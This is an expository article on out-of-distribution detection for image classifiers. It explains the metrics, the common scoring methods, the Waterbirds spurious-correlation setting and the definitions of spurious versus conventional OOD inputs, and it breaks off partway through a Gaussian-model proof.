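# Spurious and non-spurious inputs in the definition of out-of-distribution detection

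## What an out-of-distribution detector is asked to do

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs for which none of a trained classifier's labels is correct. For example, a neural network that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds will still return one of those two labels when given a photograph of a boat on a lake. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) opens with this case. The waterbirds in the training photographs were mostly on water, so the network came to rely on the water and labels the boat a waterbird with high confidence. A detector running alongside the classifier should reject the photograph before anyone acts on the label.

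Most classifiers rely on the closed-world assumption that every future input will come from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. No food label is correct for a selfie, so the system should decline to choose one or pass the picture to a person. In most of this literature, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one whose true class is not among the training classes.

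### The decision rule and its metrics

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \qquad \text{reject } x \text{ as OOD if } S(x) < \lambda.$$

Researchers typically set $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. OOD inputs play no part in that choice, which is realistic, since nobody has a list of everything a deployed classifier will meet. The cost on the ID side is then fixed in advance: the detector turns away one legitimate input in twenty. What remains to measure is how many OOD inputs get through, and the usual figure for this is FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at the 95% threshold. Lower is better. (Some papers report the share it rejects, which is 100% minus FPR95.)

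Ten invented scores are enough to show the calculation.

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID inputs | 9.6, 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 6.2 |
| Five OOD inputs | 8.0, 6.8, 5.1, 3.9, 2.5 |

With only five ID inputs, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so $\lambda$ is 6.2. Two OOD inputs score above that threshold, at 8.0 and 6.8, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

The other standard metric, AUROC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as $\lambda$ varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, note that this area equals the probability that a random ID input outscores a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The toy set has 25 ID-OOD pairs. The top three ID inputs outscore all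 five OOD inputs, the ID input at 7.7 outscores four, and the one at 6.2 outscores three. That is 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 88%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs, while AUROC averages over many thresholds that nobody would deploy. If the weakest ID input had scored 2.0 instead of 6.2, the threshold would drop to 2.0 and the detector would accept every OOD input. FPR95 would jump to 100%, but AUROC would fall only to 19/25, or 76%. Plain accuracy is a worse measure than either, because a detector that accepts everything scores highly whenever OOD inputs are rare.

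### Four scores

The probability density of the training data at $x$, as estimated by a generative model, is a natural choice of $S(x)$ but works badly in practice. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, recount Nalisnick and colleagues' finding that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of subjects such as dogs, trucks and horses, gave a higher likelihood to house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Much of the field therefore computes the score from the classifier instead.

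Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort these scores by where in the network they come from. An output-based detector uses only the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, the network's raw outputs for its $K$ classes. A feature-based detector uses the network's internal representation of the input to compute a score that can't be computed from the logits alone.

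**Maximum softmax probability** is output-based. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the score is the largest of them:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline in a paper that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They knew that this probability is a poor absolute measure of confidence, since their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But a threshold could still be used because OOD inputs tended to get lower values than ID inputs.

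**Energy** is also output-based. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy $E(x)$ so that ID inputs tend to have low values, and use its negative as the score:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a temperature parameter, here set to 1. The result is a smooth approximation of the largest logit. The score remains in wide use, according to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

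With two classes, logits of (10, 2) and (5, −3) both give a maximum softmax probability of 0.9997, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, but their negative energies are about 10 and 5. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN house number with softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The logarithm of the softmax score equals the energy plus the largest logit. For ID inputs, the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so the two terms partly cancel and the softmax score loses information that would have helped the detector.

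**Mahalanobis distance** is feature-based. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the network's features $h(x)$, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and score an input by its distance to the closest mean:

$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

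The covariance matrix rescales the space so a deviation counts for more in directions where the training features hardly vary. Lee and colleagues prefer features to outputs because a classifier can be very confident about an input that is far from both its decision boundary and the training data. Their full method computes the score at several layers and learns a weight for each layer from validation samples, whereas Zhang and Ranganath use only the layer before the output. Results reported under the same method name are therefore not always comparable.

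**Gram matrices** give another feature-based score, due to Sastry and Oore. At layer $l$, the activations form a matrix $F_l$ with one row per channel, and each entry of the Gram matrix $G_l = F_l F_l^{\top}$ measures how strongly two channels are active together. The method records the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images of each predicted class. A test image then collects a deviation $\delta_l(x)$ at each layer, which is the sum of its relative excesses beyond the ranges for its own predicted class, and the score is

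$$S_{\text{Gram}}(x) = -\sum_l \frac{\delta_l(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\delta_l]},$$

with the average deviation on held-out ID data in the denominator. (Sastry and Oore also compute the matrices from higher powers of the activations, up to the tenth, to emphasise the strongest ones.) If the network labels an image a dog and the channel correlations are unlike those of the training dogs, the score is low.

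None of the four formulas contains a term that separates the object in a photograph from its background. If water raises the waterbird logit, the softmax and energy scores can rise too. If the features encode water, those of a boat on a lake may be close to the waterbird mean. Gram matrices are commonly used to encode texture and pattern, and backgrounds contain plenty of both.

### Birds, backgrounds and the correlation r

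To study that problem, researchers need to say which cues belong to the object. An invariant feature is a cue that makes an input a member of its class wherever it appears, such as the shape of a bird's beak or claws. An environmental feature comes from the setting and does not determine the class. The standard example is a water background. (Some papers call invariant features core or semantic, and environmental features nuisance or spurious.) A spurious correlation is a statistical link between an environmental feature and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Spurious correlations also occur in text. In datasets where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, words like "never" correlate with contradiction because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences.

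Papers in this literature often use the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) for research on classification. They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

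Because the backgrounds are pasted in, the strength of the link is a dial that an experimenter can turn. Ming and colleagues define it as

$$r = P(\text{water} \mid \text{waterbird}) = P(\text{land} \mid \text{landbird})$$

and train classifiers at $r$ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.5 the background carries no information about the bird. Above that, it becomes a tempting shortcut: a classifier that ignored the bird completely and answered "waterbird" for every water scene would be right with probability exactly $r$, whatever the mix of the two classes.

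The original dataset corresponds to $r$ = 0.95, so a classifier that used only the background would reach 95% average accuracy and get every waterbird on land wrong. Sagawa and colleagues found that a standard network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network had classified all its training images correctly, including the rare combinations, so the failure appears only on new photographs. These results are consistent with a network that uses both the bird and the background.

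The Waterbirds dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. Asgari and colleagues reported this error in 2022, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) attributes an odd pattern in worst-group accuracy to it. Small differences between methods in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds are therefore somewhat suspect.

### Detection and generalisation

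In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a system should refuse to label inputs that belong to no known class, such as a boat on the ocean shown to a bird classifier. A waterbird in a bamboo forest also differs from the typical training image, but it belongs to a known class, so the classifier should label it correctly despite the background. This second task is called OOD generalisation.

Yang and colleagues tie the two tasks to two kinds of distribution shift: covariate shift, where inputs look different but still belong to the training classes, and semantic shift, where the classes themselves change. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images $P(x)$ that leaves $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given the image, unchanged. Under its definition of semantic shift, the training and test sets share no labels. In a driving example from *Feed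 Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), a model trained in sunny weather should still recognise a car in the snow, but should reject a deer if its training data had none. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) makes the same division and leaves generalisation outside its scope.

In the neighbouring field that Yang and colleagues call sensory anomaly detection, however, the system should flag covariate shift. Industrial inspection is one application. Whether an input should be rejected depends on the detector's purpose. Zhang and Ranganath point out that a manufacturer wants to detect defective products on the usual factory floor, but has little interest in flagging a working product in a new setting.

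### The usual test

To measure detection, researchers need OOD inputs, and the easiest way to get them is to use another dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of scenes from another collection as the OOD inputs; for a classifier of handwritten digits they used, among other things, letters in printed typefaces. This became the common practice, which *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark of many detection methods, describes as treating one entire dataset as ID and collecting several others that share no categories with it. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues tested on six image sets: one of house numbers, one of textures and four of scenes.

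Later benchmarks refined the choice of datasets. *OpenOOD* separates near-OOD sets, which differ from the training data only in their classes, from far-OOD sets, which also differ visibly in style. For CIFAR-10, its successor *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) uses CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, both collections of everyday object photographs, as near-OOD sets, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD sets. It also corrects a mistake in the original, where the auxiliary OOD images used to train some detectors shared classes with the OOD test sets. This overlap turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

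Because the two datasets have disjoint labels, every acceptance of an image from the second is an error. Disjoint labels don't restrict what else the images contain. Ming and colleagues follow the common practice for their bird classifiers, using house numbers and two sets of scene photographs as OOD images. An image of a house number contains no bird, lake or forest. A detector can reject it because the bird is missing or because the background is unfamiliar, and its FPR95 will be the same in both cases.

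## Where the usual definition leaves out inputs with familiar surroundings

Ming and colleagues propose a model of the data in which the object and its setting vary separately. An input is

$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e),$$

where $z_{\text{inv}}$ holds the invariant features, which depend on the class label $y$, $z_e$ holds the environmental features, which depend on the environment $e$, and $\tau$ turns the two into pixels. For the bird classifier the label set is $\mathcal{Y}$ = {waterbird, landbird} and the set of training environments is $\mathcal{E}$ = {water, land}.

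Ming and colleagues then define two kinds of OOD input. In both, the object's features $z_{\bar{Y}}$ come from a class $\bar{Y}$ outside $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$\text{spurious OOD: } x = \tau(z_{\bar{Y}}, z_e), \; e \in \mathcal{E}; \qquad \text{non-spurious OOD: } x = \tau(z_{\bar{Y}}, z_{\bar{e}}), \; \bar{e} \notin \mathcal{E}.$$

A boat on a lake is a spurious OOD input because boats are a new class but the training data contains water. A cat indoors is a non-spurious OOD input because neither the cat nor the room resembles anything in the training data. Ming and colleagues also call non-spurious inputs "conventional" because most standard benchmarks consist of them.

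### What the usual definition already includes

Ming and colleagues motivate their model by saying that the definition of OOD is often vague and falls short of what people want from it. Whether that is fair depends on which definition they mean. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) give two in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their general definition is that an OOD input is one generated by a distribution other than the training distribution. For their own work they use a narrower definition, in which an input is OOD if its label is not in $\mathcal{Y}$.

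Both definitions are still in use. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) uses the label definition. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the distribution definition and counts covariate shift as well as semantic shift.

Under the label definition, the boat on the lake is OOD because "boat" is not among the labels, regardless of the water around it. Ming and colleagues' general description of OOD data, as samples whose label set does not intersect $\mathcal{Y}$, also includes it. The standard definition, read this way, therefore covers the boat, but the test sets omit it. A researcher can adopt the label definition, test only on house numbers and textures, and report a low FPR95 without learning anything about boats. Because the definition places no condition on the surroundings and researchers habitually borrow a whole second dataset for testing, OOD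 comes to mean "visibly different" in practice.

The distribution definition also covers the boat, since a distribution of bird photographs doesn't generate boats. But it depends on where an input came from, and a detector receives only the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that scores computed from a classifier don't measure where an input came from. A softmax score measures uncertainty about which training label to assign, and a feature distance is unreliable because ID and OOD features can overlap. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that whether an input is OOD should depend on the trained model as well as the data, and that a definition based only on the data describes outlier detection.

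Familiar surroundings begin to matter when a detector applies the distribution definition through density, rejecting any input that is improbable under the training data.

### Low density and the share of the background

Ren and colleagues suppose that every input has a background component $x_B$ and a semantic component $x_S$, and that the two arise independently. Then

$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S), \qquad \log p(x) = \log p(x_B) + \log p(x_S).$$

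The background takes up most of the pixels in many photographs. The invented numbers below illustrate what can happen when a density model trained on the birds is given a photograph of a boat.

| Photograph | $\log p(x_B)$ | $\log p(x_S)$ | $\log p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on calm water | −900 | −160 | −1,060 |
| Waterbird on choppy water | −1,100 | −100 | −1,200 |

The bird fits the training data better than the boat does by 60 units. But the choppy water around the bird is harder to predict than the calm water around the boat, which lowers the bird's score by 200 units, so the boat ends up with the higher density. Any threshold that accepts this bird also accepts the boat. If both photographs were close-ups with little water in the frame, the semantic difference would outweigh the background difference and the boat would score lower. The density rule's result therefore depends on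 how much of the input is background. Ren and colleagues mention this case in a parenthesis, an OOD input "with the same background but different semantic component", two years before Ming and colleagues' preprint.

Ren and colleagues' image experiments support the account. They trained a generative model on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes on a black background, and tested it on handwritten digits, also on a black background. The model gave the digits higher likelihoods than the clothes, and the AUROC was 9.1%, far worse than chance. The proportion of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood. When they plotted each pixel's contribution to the likelihood, the background pixels contributed most of the total and accounted for the digits' high scores.

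Their remedy is a second model, trained on corrupted copies of the training data. They replace pixels at random, usually 10 to 20% of them, which destroys the shapes of the objects but preserves the general statistics of the background. The score is the ratio of the two likelihoods:

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_{\theta}(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_{\theta}(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S),$$

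where $p_{\theta}$ is the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. If both predict the background equally well, the background terms cancel. Suppose that in the invented example the background model gives a semantic term of −170 to boat and bird alike. The boat's ratio is then 10 and the bird's is 70, which is the right order.

The ratio raised the AUROC from 9.1% to 99.6% for digits against clothes, and from 9.5% to 93.1% for house numbers against CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues achieved these gains partly by tuning the corruption rate on a different set of OOD examples. They concede that splitting an input into background and semantic parts is not always easy, so they estimate the background indirectly.

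The same problem occurs in DNA, which has no scenery. Ren and colleagues began with bacterial DNA, where a classifier trained on some bacterial classes will encounter many others. They cite estimates that 60 to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria not yet identified. The background statistic is the percentage of bases that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and tends to be similar in related groups. A sequence from an unknown class could get a high likelihood because of its G and C content alone. The plain likelihood gave an AUROC of 62.6% and the ratio gave 75.5%, so removing the background helped but left many unknown bacteria undetected.

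Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, think that low density was the wrong criterion from the start. Let the training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the OOD data come from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The OOD values all cluster around 0, where the training density is highest. Their average log density is −0.92, against −1.42 for the training data itself. The density in this example is exact, so poor estimation can't be the explanation. (They add that in high dimensions a Gaussian's density is highest at a centre near which almost no samples fall, so a shortage of training samples somewhere does not imply a low density there.)

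Zhang and Ranganath, however, think estimation error probably explains the failures of generative models on images. They also observe that a perfect density estimate over a network's features would catch every OOD input with familiar surroundings if the features kept all the information needed to tell the new object from the old ones. This would hold even if the features also encoded the surroundings, such as water.

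The two positions can be reconciled. In the Gaussian example, every OOD value could just as well have been a training value. But a boat on a lake could not have been drawn from a distribution of bird photographs, so its exact density under that distribution is zero, and the density definition in principle counts the boat as OOD. In practice the density has to be estimated, and Zhang and Ranganath explain why familiar surroundings make the estimate fragile. If most dimensions of the features describe the setting, the boat and the bird differ in only a few of them, and a modest error in those few is enough to hide the difference.

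### Four combinations and a rare one

Crossing known and new classes with known and new environments gives four combinations. The verdicts in this table are those of the label definition.

| | Environment in the training data | Environment not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Class in the training data** | Waterbird on a lake: accept | Waterbird in an indoor aviary: accept |
| **Class not in the training data** | Boat on a lake: reject (spurious OOD) | Cat indoors: reject (non-spurious OOD) |

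Definitions differ on whether the waterbird in the aviary is OOD. Under the distribution definition, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* would count it as OOD because of the covariate shift, whereas Ming and colleagues assign such cases to generalisation. "Full-spectrum" detection requires the detector to accept the bird, and under failure-based definitions the answer depends on whether the classifier labels it correctly. The bottom row of the table is undisputed, but the standard test sets concentrate on its right-hand cell.

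A detector that responded only to unfamiliar settings would score very well on a benchmark of indoor cats and waterbirds on lakes. But it would accept the boat and reject the bird in the aviary, which are both mistakes under the label definition.

The table also puts rare pairings of class and environment in the same cell as common ones. A waterbird in a bamboo forest belongs to a known class in a known environment, so it falls in the top left cell with the waterbird on the lake, although the training data contains very few examples of it. Ming and colleagues define a group $g = (y, e)$ for each pairing of a label with an environment. All four groups of bird and background are in-distribution, however small they are. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the common pairings majority groups and the uncommon ones minority groups.

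Rare pairings can make up a substantial fraction of the data. In a second task, Ming and colleagues train a classifier to tell grey hair from other hair colours in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and treat gender as the environment. The training set has 6,136 grey-haired men and 6,136 women with other hair colours, but only 1,262 grey-haired women and 1,262 men with other hair colours. A detector that rejected the two rare groups as unusual would exclude 17% of the training set, all of it legitimate input.

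The usual threshold does little to prevent this mistake when the correlation is very strong. With $r$ = 0.95, as in the original Waterbirds data, the rare pairings are 5% of the total. A detector could reject all of them, accept all the other birds, and still accept 95% of ID inputs. If the ID test images had the same mix as the training images, FPR95 would not reveal the mistake. Finding it would require reporting the acceptance rate for each group separately.

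The rare pairings are also a problem for Ren and colleagues' decomposition, which assumes for simplicity that background and content are independent. A spurious correlation makes them dependent. At $r$ = 0.95, only one waterbird in twenty appears on land. A model that learned this would give the waterbird in the forest a lower likelihood than the product of the separate likelihoods of bird and background. A background model trained on images with the birds corrupted might not cancel the difference, because the likelihood ratio is designed to remove the effect of an easily predicted background rather than that of an unusual pairing.

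### Shared nuisances and similar classes

Zhang and Ranganath restate the definitions in a way that separates two things the word "spurious" runs together. They call the environmental feature a nuisance, $z$, and write $\mathcal{Y}_{tr}$ and $\mathcal{Z}_{tr}$ for the labels and nuisance values that occur in training. A shared-nuisance OOD input has

$$y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{tr}, \qquad z \in \mathcal{Z}_{tr}.$$

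If $z \notin \mathcal{Z}_{tr}$ instead, the input is an ordinary OOD input with a new nuisance. The definition doesn't require the nuisance to be correlated with the class. For example, water has to occur in the training data, but not more often with waterbirds than with landbirds.

Zhang and Ranganath define the correlation separately, through a family of distributions that differ from the training distribution $p_D$ only in how nuisances and labels go together:

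$$p_{D'}(x, y, z) = p_D(x \mid y, z)\; p_{D'}(z \mid y)\; p_D(y).$$

In the bird example, each member of the family contains waterbirds and landbirds in the same proportions, and a given bird on a given background looks the same in all of them. The members differ in how often each kind of bird appears on each background. They call the relationship between nuisance and label spurious because it changes from one member to another. Spuriousness therefore depends on how the data pairs birds with backgrounds, whereas sharing depends on how a single test input relates to the training set.

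When $r$ = 0.5, the background is uninformative, but Ming and colleagues' "spurious" test images still share their environments with the training data. An energy detector accepted about 60% of these images at the 95% threshold, compared with 15 to 23% for the three non-spurious sets. The 60% figure is an average over only four runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The test sets also differ in more than their environments, so the whole gap can't be attributed to shared environments. Still, the result suggests that correlation isn't the only source of difficulty.

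"Shared-nuisance OOD" is therefore the more accurate name for the boat on the lake, though later papers often keep the older term. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives the example of a classifier of dogs, wolves and foxes whose training photographs link those animals with grass. A cat on grass is spurious OOD, while a cat on a laptop is non-spurious. The paper defines spurious features as correlated with the label but not causally relevant to it, so the features that a spurious OOD input shares with the training data must also be correlated with the label.

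In 2026, Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, added a further property. Regmi assumes that the known and new invariant features form disjoint sets, as do the known and new environments, and defines conventional and spurious OOD much as Ming and colleagues do. Either kind can also be fine-grained, which means that the new invariant features are close to known ones:

$$x'_{\text{inv}} \approx x_{\text{inv}}.$$

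His example for the bird classifier is a hen, which looks much more like the training birds than a boat does. The hen is fine-grained whether it stands in a forest or a kitchen. A similar class and a familiar setting are therefore separate sources of difficulty, and a photograph can have both, one or neither.

| New object | On a lake | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training birds | Hen: fine-grained and spurious | Hen: fine-grained and conventional |
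| Unlike the training birds | Boat: spurious | Cat: conventional |

Ming and colleagues also point out that benchmarks using CIFAR-100 as OOD data for CIFAR-10 test whether a detector can recognise new classes that resemble the old ones. A boat and a waterbird have little in common as objects, but their photographs are similar because both show water. Good results on similar classes therefore don't show that a detector can handle shared surroundings.

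The hen, however, may not be OOD. In Waterbirds, every species other than seabirds and waterfowl counts as a landbird, so the classifier should accept a hen. It is OOD only if "landbird" means the particular species in the training set. We therefore have to define what the labels in $\mathcal{Y}$ cover before we can say that a label lies outside $\mathcal{Y}$.

### What the two-way split leaves unclear

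Ming and colleagues illustrate spurious OOD with a boat, but their spurious test set for Waterbirds consists of land and water scenes from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. Zhang and Ranganath use the same source and give the new class as {no bird}. An empty lake and a boat on a lake both lack a bird, but the boat is also something the training data never contained, and a detector could in principle respond to its hull or sail. The empty lake contains nothing unfamiliar, so the only evidence that it is OOD is the absence of a bird. A detector sensitive to new shapes might catch the boat and miss the lake, while one that checks for a beak and feathers could catch both.

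The formal definitions don't make clear which case they cover. The formula $\tau(z_{\bar{Y}}, z_e)$ requires features of some out-of-class label, which fits the boat. The verbal definition requires only that the input contain environmental features and no invariant feature of the training classes, which fits the lake as well. The paper's other tasks also differ on this point. For CelebA, the spurious OOD inputs are bald men, who count as OOD because they lack hair. For ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, the classifier learns only 0 and 1, and the spurious OOD inputs are other digits on the same colours. ColorMNIST is the only one of the three test sets that clearly puts a new object in a familiar setting.

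Bald men raise the same problem as the hen. Zhang and Ranganath's version of the CelebA task has the classes "blond" and "not blond", with bald people as the OOD inputs. But a bald man is literally not blond, so he fits the second class. He is OOD only if that class means people who have hair of another colour. Ming and colleagues make the requirement for hair explicit in their own task, where they write "nongrey hair".

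Surroundings can also be partly familiar. A boat at a dock combines familiar water with an unfamiliar quay, but the definitions require an environment to be either in $\mathcal{E}$ or outside it. Ming and colleagues class two sets of scene photographs, iSUN and LSUN, as non-spurious along with the house numbers, but note that the scenes are more like the training images than the numbers are. At $r$ = 0.7, their detector accepted 43% of the images in each scene set and 26% of the house numbers. If the scenes share some features with the training backgrounds, their higher acceptance rate may be a milder form of the same failure, which a two-way split cannot describe.

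Whether an input counts as spurious OOD also depends on how finely one describes the environments. If "land" is an environment in $\mathcal{E}$, a camel in a desert counts as spurious OOD, even though the desert looks nothing like the forests in the training images. A very fine description has the opposite problem. When nobody has recorded the environment of each image, Zhang and Ranganath suggest using the outer border of the picture as a substitute for the background. Two photographs almost never have identical borders, so if $z$ is the border itself, hardly any new image satisfies $z \in \mathcal{Z}_{tr}$. One then has to replace the membership test with a measure of similarity and choose how similar is similar enough.

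All of this assumes that someone has decided which features are environmental. Zhang and Ranganath list as a limitation of their method that the user must know the nuisances in advance and be able to specify them. Whether the training data could reveal them is a separate problem. The decision depends on the task and can't be made from the picture alone. Water is environmental for a classifier of birds, but for a classifier of habitats trained on the same photographs, water would be the invariant feature and the bird would be incidental. An environmental feature also doesn't have to be part of the surroundings. Ming and colleagues treat gender as an environment in CelebA, although it belongs to the person in the photograph as much as hair does.

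Zhang and Wischik doubt that "semantics" has a rigorous meaning apart from a choice of environmental features. They prefer to treat detection as a comparison between the training distribution and a second distribution that stands in for the OOD data. The semantics of the training data are then whatever features the second distribution lacks. Ren and colleagues' method does this, with the corrupted images as the second distribution. This rule is exact, but choosing the comparison data amounts to choosing the environmental features. If the comparison data are photographs of empty lakes and forests, the birds are the semantic content, and a likelihood ratio should favour images that contain them. If the photographs instead show the same birds indoors, the semantic content is the water and the trees, and a high ratio would be a reason to accept the image of the boat.

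## A proof that familiar surroundings can produce high confidence

Ming and colleagues prove that, in a simple model of the data, the setting alone can make a classifier assign any confidence below 100% to an input with no feature of either training class. Most of the construction comes from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), a paper about generalisation to new environments.

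### Two classes with Gaussian features

Let the label $y$ be 1 (waterbird) with probability $\eta$ and −1 (landbird) otherwise. Given the label, the features follow Gaussian distributions:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features of waterbirds scatter around $\mu_{\text{inv}}$ and those of landbirds around $-\mu_{\text{inv}}$, with the same mean and variance in every environment. The environmental mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ differ between environments. (The opposite means only simplify the algebra. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that their results extend to arbitrary means.)

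"Environment" means something different here than in the definition of spurious OOD inputs, where water was an environment and $z_e$ depended only on the environment. In this proof, $z_e$ also depends on the label within each environment, so if water were an environment, the water behind waterbirds would have to look different from the water behind landbirds. An environment is easier to picture as a region where someone took photographs, with its own link between birds and scenery. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word "spurious" for these features, because if the label causes a feature, the correlation between them is real.

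Suppose that a network combines the features linearly into $\Phi = M_{\text{inv}} z_{\text{inv}} + M_e z_e$. Given the label, $\Phi$ is Gaussian too, with mean $y\,\mu_\Phi$ and covariance $\Sigma_\Phi$, where

$$\mu_\Phi = M_{\text{inv}}\mu_{\text{inv}} + M_e\mu_e, \qquad \Sigma_\Phi = \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 M_{\text{inv}}M_{\text{inv}}^{\top} + \sigma_e^2 M_e M_e^{\top}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "waterbird" are the log ratio of the two class densities plus the log ratio of the class frequencies. Both classes have the same covariance, so the quadratic terms in the densities cancel and a linear expression remains:

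$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid\Phi)}{P(y=-1\mid\Phi)} = 2\,\Phi^{\top}\Sigma_\Phi^{-1}\mu_\Phi + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The optimal classifier is linear, with coefficient $2\Sigma_\Phi^{-1}\mu_\Phi$ (Lemma 1). If the features are independent, each one's weight is twice its mean divided by its variance. The invariant features therefore have weight $2\mu_{\text{inv}}/\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ in every region, while the environmental features have weight $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, which varies by region.

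### A shortcut with the same weight in every region

That difference could help a network learn to ignore environmental features. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment. Environmental features should fail this test because the best weights for them vary between environments, but some combination of them may pass.

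In the invented example below, the photographs come from two regions, and $z_e$ measures the amount of reeds and open water in each picture.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird mean $\mu_e$ (reeds, open water) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Variance $\sigma_e^2$ | 1 | 2 |
| Optimal weights on the two features | (−2, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Waterbird mean of 0.6 × reeds + 0.8 × open water | 1 | 2 |
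| Variance of that combination | 1 | 2 |
| Optimal weight on that combination | 2 | 2 |

Reeds are evidence of a landbird in region 1 and of a waterbird in region 2, and the weight on open water differs by a factor of four between the regions. But their combination has a weight of exactly 2 in both regions, because its mean and variance both double from one region to the other. A search for a shared classifier would not rule it out, although it includes no features of the birds themselves.

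Lemma 2 is the general version. If there are no more training environments than environmental dimensions ($E \le d_e$), and the environmental means are linearly independent, then there is a direction $p$ of length 1 and a positive number $\beta$ such that

$$\frac{p^{\top}\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta \quad \text{for every training environment } e.$$

The condition amounts to $E$ linear equations, $Aq = b$, where the rows of the matrix $A$ are the means and the entries of the vector $b$ are the variances. These equations have a solution because the rows of $A$ are linearly independent, and the shortest solution is $q = A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}b$. Scaling $q$ to length 1 gives $p$, which Ming and colleagues call a "short-cut", with $\beta = 1/\lVert q \rVert$. In the example, $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\beta = 1$. The best classifier on the features $[z_{\text{inv}},\, p^{\top}z_e]$ has the weights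 $2\mu_{\text{inv}}/\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ and $2\beta$, neither of which depends on the environment.

Training also favours the shortcut. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the classifier with the shortcut has a strictly lower training risk than the one without it, since it has more information about the label. Lemma 3, also theirs, goes further: a classifier that uses only the shortcut and ignores the bird can beat the best invariant classifier. This happens in every environment where

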